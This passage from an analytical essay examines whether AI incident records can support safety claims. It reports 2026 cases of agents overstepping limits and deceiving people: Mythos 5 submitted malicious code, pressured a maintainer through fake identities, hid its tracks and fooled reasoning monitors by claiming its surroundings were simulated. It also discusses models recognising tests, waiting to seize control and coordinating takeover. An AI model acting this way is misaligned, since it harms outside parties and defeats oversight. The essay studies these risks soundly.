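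Work inside AI companies may be changing more slowly than these tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own research. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that is typical, old records stay relevant for longer. A developer can see how long its users' tasks are in its own logs, so it doesn't have to settle this disagreement.

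A mistake early in a session can affect everything after it, so it is probably too optimistic to assume that models fail at a constant rate per hour of work. Under that assumption, the developer could count hours, and a ten-hour task would be about ten times as risky as a one-hour task. If early mistakes do affect later work, the whole session is one demand, as it was for the operating system that ran from start-up to shutdown, and the developer can't count a thousand steps within it as independent trials.

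### What a usable record would contain

A developer who wants to use operating experience in a safety case should keep a separate record for each version of the model. Each record should list the standing instructions, tools and filters in use, and when they changed. It should also give the number of requests and sessions, and how long the sessions lasted, so that an assessor can see how many examples there are of the longest tasks.

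The record should also group the traffic into clusters by customer, language, type of task and near-identical prompt, and give the number of clusters and the size of the largest. If a single customer sent 400 million of the billion requests and r is 0.01, those 400 million count as only about 100 independent requests. The developer should state which earlier failures it used to estimate r, and also give the effective sample size for a higher r. Different groupings give different effective sample sizes, so an outside assessor needs enough access to try another grouping.

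The developer should count deliberate attacks separately and record the date each method first appeared, because attacks are not a random sample. For claims about dispositions, the developer should list the models it has trained and the data, base models and training methods they share.

Finally, the record needs to include how many requests people or automated systems checked for failures, and how often those checks miss a failure. Without those figures, a failure that nobody noticed counts as a success.

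## Whether AI failures give usable warning

A precursor prevents an accident only if five things happen. It has to occur before the accident, somebody has to notice it, and that person has to report it to people who can act. Those people then have to recognise it as part of a dangerous sequence and make a repair that works. Before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer had noticed the danger and written it down, but the warning never reached the plants.

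AI developers had several chances to go through these steps in 2026, when AI agents attacked real systems during security tests. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.

### A hacking exercise that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Each agent had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

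In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

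Those nine runs are not nine independent warnings, because one agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. The institute had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But in other runs an agent went out of bounds even though it had the instructions it needed.

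Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the behaviour unsurprising in agents with open internet access and no filters. Those conditions explain how Mythos 5 could attack a stranger, but not why it continued when the evidence suggested he was real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that question for the institute. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet.

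With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when it continued the task instead, it kept attacking in every run, even with 16 added facts. A further section telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also often attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would harm real people. A developer who had only asked these models about such attacks would have received a reassuring answer.

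### Earlier signs

Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems, all during exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

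Järviniemi and colleagues also list incidents involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, so the problem is not confined to one developer.

Anthropic had already reported milder incidents, in which Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials without permission and Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business. The company regards the later incidents as more severe cases of the same two faults, recklessness in pursuing a task and a bias towards conclusions that let the model carry on. For this kind of failure, at least, warnings came well before any catastrophe.

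### Who noticed, and how late

The institute discovered its incident because an agent sent data through Tor, an anonymity network, which set off a general security alarm. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise.

Other organisations took longer to notice failures. OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks what their agents had done that spring, according to a *Washington Post* article excerpted in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. The fourth happened in January, but staff found it only in August, after they came across transcripts the search had missed. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its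 agents internally.

Anthropic also tested whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But the monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had justified the attack by repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors accepted that claim.

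Some harm never appears in a developer's logs, because users can be satisfied with bad advice. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many important failures are plausible enough to become part of normal work before anyone sees them as hazards. People who keep getting good answers check them less, so the first sign that they trust the system too much may be an error with serious consequences. The paper offers a framework for finding such failures but doesn't estimate how common they are.

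### Who has to report

American nuclear plants must report the loss of a safety system even if nobody is hurt, whereas the main AI laws mostly require a report only after harm.

The EU's AI Act covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for those that sign it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. Anyone can add to the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

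| Scheme | Who reports | What | How soon | To whom | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Generally not, though the code covers serious security breaches |
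| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | Only the deception category |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm or near harm involving AI | No deadline | The public | Yes |
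| Paris Call | Signatories | Serious incidents | No deadline | Shared alerts | No explicit duty |

The deception category in SB 53 is the closest either law comes to requiring reports of precursors. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

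Neither law clearly required anyone to report the institute's July incident. The institute is not a developer, the attack injured nobody, and Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer rather than Anthropic. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The public learned of the incident because the institute chose to publish it, a week after discovering it.

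Reports to California may also be slow to help other developers. The state keeps them out of public records and will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. This protects sensitive details, but another developer whose system has the same fault may need to know within days. The public AI Incident Database normally lists incidents already reported elsewhere, so it won't usually include those a company has kept private.

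Legislators could require reports of any unauthorised action against an outside system, whether or not it caused harm. Developers would have to define the category narrowly enough to exclude trivial errors, as nuclear regulators do with their thresholds. The institute's incident and all four of Anthropic's would clearly still qualify.

### What an event scores

People who receive a report still have to judge how serious it is. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July, four days before the trouble in the British exercise began. That left the institute little time to react, but it admits it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

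In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote.

Nuclear analysts can score an event with a model of the plant, tracing sequences of failures towards one outcome, core damage. AI has no agreed model of this kind, and it could contribute to many different kinds of disaster. No one has good failure rates for its safeguards either.

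Suppose maintainers approve one in 20 malicious submissions like the one in July. A single attempt would then have a 5% chance of success, but an agent that tried 20 projects, each with the same independent chance, would get its code into at least one of them 64% of the time. The score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the agent makes, which has no close equivalent in a model of pumps and valves.

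Shared causes of failure make the calculation harder. If a monitor and a human reviewer each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, one attack in 100 gets past both. But if the same persuasive explanation fools both of them in half the cases that the monitor misses, at least one attack in 20 gets past both.

Researchers have begun to build parts of such a model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors using it trace paths from an AI system to harm and estimate bands of likelihood and severity. Järviniemi and colleagues divide an attack through outside software into five stages, from investigating a target to delivering malicious code, and measure how often each AI model reaches each stage. Anthropic rated three of its incidents on a scale from green to red for several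 kinds of misbehaviour, but it calls those ratings subjective.

The closest thing to a precursor score comes from replays, in which researchers restart a model many times from the same point in a recorded event and count how often it goes on to do harm. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that the target was real. In most replays it continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck, and judging the event by that outcome alone would have underestimated the danger.

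But replays estimate only what the model would do next. To complete the score, researchers would also need to know how often the safeguards work. Anthropic found that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Even if those three were a random sample of attacks, a filter that misses 63% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of blocking all three.

### Whether the repairs worked

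After the July incident, the institute began tightening control of internet access, adding monitors that can stop a run, and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route. Engineers can test these repairs directly, for instance by trying to reach a forbidden website from inside the exercise, but it is much harder to test whether a developer has repaired the model.

Newer models appear far better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, usually several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 never did so in 300 runs.

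Those newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better, just recognise the test, or both. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain at least part of the improvement. It found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

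A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested, and we can calculate how much weaker. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without an attack would put the attack rate below 1%. But if the model suspects a test in 90% of runs, and always behaves well when it does, only 30 runs are informative and the limit rises to 10%. If it recognises every test, the record provides no evidence about how it behaves outside tests. In research on whether models sabotage safety work, UK AISI found that every model it tested could reliably tell the test scenarios from real use when prompted to. Models may not do this unprompted, but testers can't assume that they won't.

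Failure rates also depend on the scenario. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% of the time. In the institute's exercises, those two newer models attacked in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests measured somewhat different behaviour, but the gap is so large that neither rate reliably predicts what the models would do in a third situation.

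Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, even when the model writes that its surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so it might have been more careful with real ones. But Mythos 5 made similar statements while attacking real people, and OpenAI found a model treating its surroundings as a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence whatever the model writes about its surroundings.

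Independent testers can help check a repair, but the July incident also disrupted their access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests and did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release. Pausing unsafe tests is sensible, but it meant that the institute, whose exercise had exposed the fault, could not check the next model until people were already using it.

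### Failures that might give no warning

People who expect AI failures to give warning can point to all these incidents. Models took reckless shortcuts in small matters before they attacked outside systems, and they were clumsy enough that investigators could reconstruct what happened. If abilities grow fairly smoothly, a model that is bad at deceiving people should appear before one that is good at it.

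The opposing view is that the worst failures would come from models that hide their intentions. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos* that, for now, a severe problem would be hard to hide from Anthropic's tests. But he thinks a model could learn fairly simple strategies in training for passing every test undetected, and that one quite likely will eventually.

The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence about recklessness than about this danger. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence in the four incidents it investigated. The agent in the British exercise did disguise its earlier activity, so concealment is already possible. But an agent that hid its work successfully would not be in the record, so the record can't show how often this happens.

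Early, clumsy deception would still be a valuable warning if developers found its cause. It would be less valuable if they just trained the model until the visible signs disappeared, because that could either remove the deception or teach the model to hide it better. Both results would look the same in the tests used for training.

Developers can get some idea of how often they miss flaws by training a hidden flaw into a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. If the auditors tested 20 such models and found the flaw in every one, the developer could be 95% confident that the auditors would miss fewer than about 14% of similar flaws. The result would be much weaker evidence about their chance of finding a flaw that nobody had planted, in a model better at hiding it.

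## Whether AI failures can be survived

If auditors miss a hidden flaw in a model, people may learn of it only when the model does harm. They can still learn from that failure if it leaves them able to investigate, repair the cause and continue. Rocket companies preserved this ability by launching without crews. A failure can meet this condition even if it kills someone. After a fatal robotaxi crash, for example, engineers may still be able to correct the software.

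### Five kinds of harm

The table ranks five harms that AI could cause, from the easiest to recover from to the hardest.

| Harm | How far one failure could spread | What people could reverse | Whether anyone could repair the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | Everyone who asks similar questions | Most mistakes, but not deaths | Yes, once somebody notices |
| Fraud | Everyone the criminals can contact | Some payments | Usually |
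| Damaging cyberattack | Every computer with the same weakness | Lost data if there are backups, but not leaks | Usually, if the tools for repair still work |
| Biological weapon | Everyone the disease can reach | Very little | Yes, but too late to stop the outbreak |
| Loss of control | Possibly everyone | Possibly nothing | Possibly nobody |

Bad advice can hurt many people even if the developer repairs the model quickly. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If one in a million of them had died after following its advice, that would have been 500 deaths, compared with 394 on board airliners in all of 2025. The deaths would have happened separately, and perhaps nobody would have connected them.

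A criminal with a language model can try to cheat millions of people, but each victim's loss is limited, and banks can sometimes stop the payments. Many victims complain, and banks and developers can learn from their complaints. The developer can then close the criminal's account, but this won't stop a criminal who has downloaded the model's weights.

Companies have so far recovered from attacks by AI agents. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how a test they were taking was graded. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented this. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing part of their training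 to improve safety.

Anthropic also told everyone affected by its own models' four intrusions, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its first three incidents and the British one on both poor operational security and the model's behaviour. Security is probably easier to fix. A larger attack could be much harder to recover from if it disabled the networks that engineers use to send fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan think better agents could plausibly give attackers an advantage over defenders.

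If a model helped someone make a contagious biological weapon, the developer could switch off the model and find out how it had helped, but the disease would keep spreading. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that trials of how much its models help people with biology gave concerning results, and that the company has blocked potential attempts to use the models for weapons (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological filters that it had missed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The absence of a known attack during that time could not have shown that the filters were complete.

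Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. It ranks last because it could remove the means of repair. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives an example from spaceflight of a failure that removed the means of repair. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) NASA had designed its Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the lander's ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

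### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for many years that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay from 2022, he accepted that researchers could learn a lot from weaker systems whose failures people would survive. But he argued that the first time somebody ran a system capable of killing everyone, its aims would already have to be safe, because if they weren't, nobody would be left to try again. He called that first run the "first critical try". He thought scientists could solve the problem if they had a century of unlimited retries, but that they would not get them.

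Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that researchers can test their methods only before an AI is able to defeat humanity, but the methods have to keep working once it is.

In his 2026 essay, Yudkowsky compares testing an AI to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test, because even a thief may return it to get the larger sum. Similarly, any experiment that people are sure to survive must use an AI that can't defeat them, and an intelligent AI may realise that it can't.

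A clean record can have three explanations: the system has safe aims, it is too weak to cause a disaster, or it gains by waiting. Suppose an assessor starts out 90% sure that a model has safe aims. If its aims are dangerous, there is a 50% chance that it will reveal them early through a clumsy attempt to act on them. Otherwise it will behave well until it can succeed. A long clean record rules out the first kind of dangerous model, which raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to about 95%. A billion more clean requests won't raise it further, because a safe model and a dangerous one that is waiting would both produce them.

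A model that waits to seize control may also lose its chance, because developers often replace models within months and the replacement might have different aims. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but has only a one-in-ten chance of still being in use by then. Waiting would lower its overall chance of success to 5%, so it would do better to act now, when it would probably fail and people could learn from the attempt. This is less reassuring if the model expects its successors to share its aims, since it could then leave the attempt to them.

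The argument also needs a reason to expect that the AI would have dangerous aims. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who include Yudkowsky and Soares, argue in *The Problem* that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue the wrong goals. Without that premise, a first critical try might be quite safe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that the first sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison. People drink it without worrying because the water is almost certainly not poisoned.

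### Four ways to lose control

Carlsmith divides the argument based on which AI systems could take over. He says systems have a "decisive strategic advantage" when they could kill or disempower everyone if they tried.

| Which systems could take over | How people might prevent them from being able to |
|---|---|
| A single system, without help from other AI | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system |
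| Several systems that can coordinate | Rely less on AI to restrain other AI, and prevent secret communication |
| Many systems that seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Hard to prevent, since cutting off communication isn't enough |
| Many systems that seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before too many others follow |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any single system from ever having this advantage. But the obvious way to stop one superintelligent hacker is to use other superintelligent systems for defence, and those systems together might be able to take over. If AI development continues unabated, he thinks some group of systems will probably be able to take over eventually. People would then be relying on those systems to choose not to.

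Systems could also fail together without a plan. Carlsmith suggests that a war or natural disaster might, at the same time, give many of them a better chance of seizing power, or that others might join in after seeing one try. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't assume their choices would be independent.

### Whether earlier failures would teach enough

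Yudkowsky's critics mainly disagree with him about how much people can learn before a final failure, and not all of them deny that some failure might be final. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as saying that people will learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he has never denied this, and that the question is whether people will learn enough.

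If AI improves gradually, developers can fix each model's faults before a slightly more capable one arrives. Yudkowsky replies that even gradual change can be too fast for this. The German army entered France in 1940 one unit at a time, but the French could not rebuild their defences between units. Bensinger and colleagues add that within a year, AI went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one.

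Whether AI failures can be survived depends on how quickly AI improves compared with how quickly people can repair it. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, which is fast enough for almost any rate of progress. But if the length of tasks that models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will roughly triple during a six-month repair.

Smaller disasters could also give people time to act before a final one. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents of 2026 support this view, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. The public reacted fiercely. But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, report that agents began breaking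 loose inside OpenAI in May. The company disclosed this at the end of July, and the public learned only in August that what had happened was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

Defences may stop an attack even if a model has dangerous aims. Kapoor and Narayanan expect more benefit from extra spending on controlling agents than on aligning them, and want separate defences against specific dangers such as biological weapons. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the AI may also have only one chance, since it would be attempting a takeover for the first time against people who could fight back. Yudkowsky accepts that people may devise clever defences, including several AI systems that restrain one another, but replies that if the whole arrangement fails, they won't get to try another.

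Lessons from weaker models help most if they still apply to stronger ones. Carlsmith notes that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt because they had practised in similar situations with less at stake. Space missions also show the limits of practice. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. According to Yudkowsky, the most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up during eleven months in weightlessness, which no test on Earth had reproduced. NASA understood the physics of its probe far better than anyone understands the inner workings of an AI model.

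Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence on whether lessons from one model transfer to the next. Mythos Preview's recklessness was a correct warning about Mythos 5, but Anthropic's changes to training did not prevent worse incidents.

### When safety depends on weakness

Developers already use experience with earlier models to argue that new ones are safe. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued from its experience with previous models that severe, hidden misalignment in the current ones was unlikely. It combined this with other evidence, such as tests of the current models and the safeguards around them, and rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report. Anthropic also acknowledged that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

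METR agreed with the rating in October, but for a different reason. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

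The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version included examples omitted from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

Whether a low risk stays low in the next model depends on why it was low. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of having dangerous aims and, if it does, a one-in-10,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, for an overall risk of one in 100,000. If the next model is just as likely to have dangerous aims but could succeed one time in ten, the risk rises to one in 100. The first model's clean record would give no warning of this, because it would almost certainly have been clean whatever the model's aims.

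METR's reviews of a related danger, that AI might take over research and development, suggest that AI models' limited abilities won't protect people for long. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do such work in key fields. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

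AI agents' unreliability also provides some protection. Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that agents have impressive abilities but are still too unreliable to take over. A plan with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99% of the time, has only a 37% chance of working if a single mistake ruins it. But if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 90%. Developers are trying to make this improvement because customers want reliable agents.

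### Losses with a heavy tail

Even when people survive every failure, the average loss so far may be a poor guide to the next one if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. A car crash, by contrast, rarely kills more than a few people, so a few hundred crashes give a good idea of how bad the next is likely to be.

Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 AI incidents cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion. The true average is about $11 million, but a record of 100 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no $10 billion incident. In that case the recorded average would be $1 million, and an insurer that relied on it would charge less than a tenth of what it needed to cover its losses.

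In many heavy-tailed distributions, the worst event has no typical size. If losses ten times as large are only ten times as rare, the next loss to exceed the previous worst has a one-in-ten chance of being more than ten times as large. The history of AI incidents is too short to show whether their losses are heavy-tailed. But many customers use copies of the same few models, so a single fault could cause a loss far larger than any so far.

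### Disasters that leave no observers

People can't look back on a disaster that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for observers to exist, not to the company.) They wrote mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions.

Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50% chance of a disaster, and each disaster has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. On average, 500 planets have no disaster, 50 survive one and 450 lose everyone. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9%, have a disaster on record. Inhabitants who took 9% as the risk of disaster would underestimate it more than fivefold.

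In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the missing observers bias what survivors should conclude from their own history. The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. A safer planet, where the chance of disaster is only 1%, is about twice as likely as a dangerous one to end up with living inhabitants and a clean record (99% against 50%). If people count their survival, a clean record therefore gives them some reason to think that their planet is one of the safer ones. If they take their survival for granted and consider only what survivors would see, they learn very little, because a clean record is almost as likely on a dangerous planet (91%) as on a safer one (99.9%).

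Thomas seems to be right that survival counts as evidence of safety, because people would be less likely to survive if the danger were high. For AI the dispute makes little practical difference because the record is so short. Even if survival counts in full, ten years without an AI catastrophe would show with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk had been below about 26%. That limit would apply only to systems like those used in that period.
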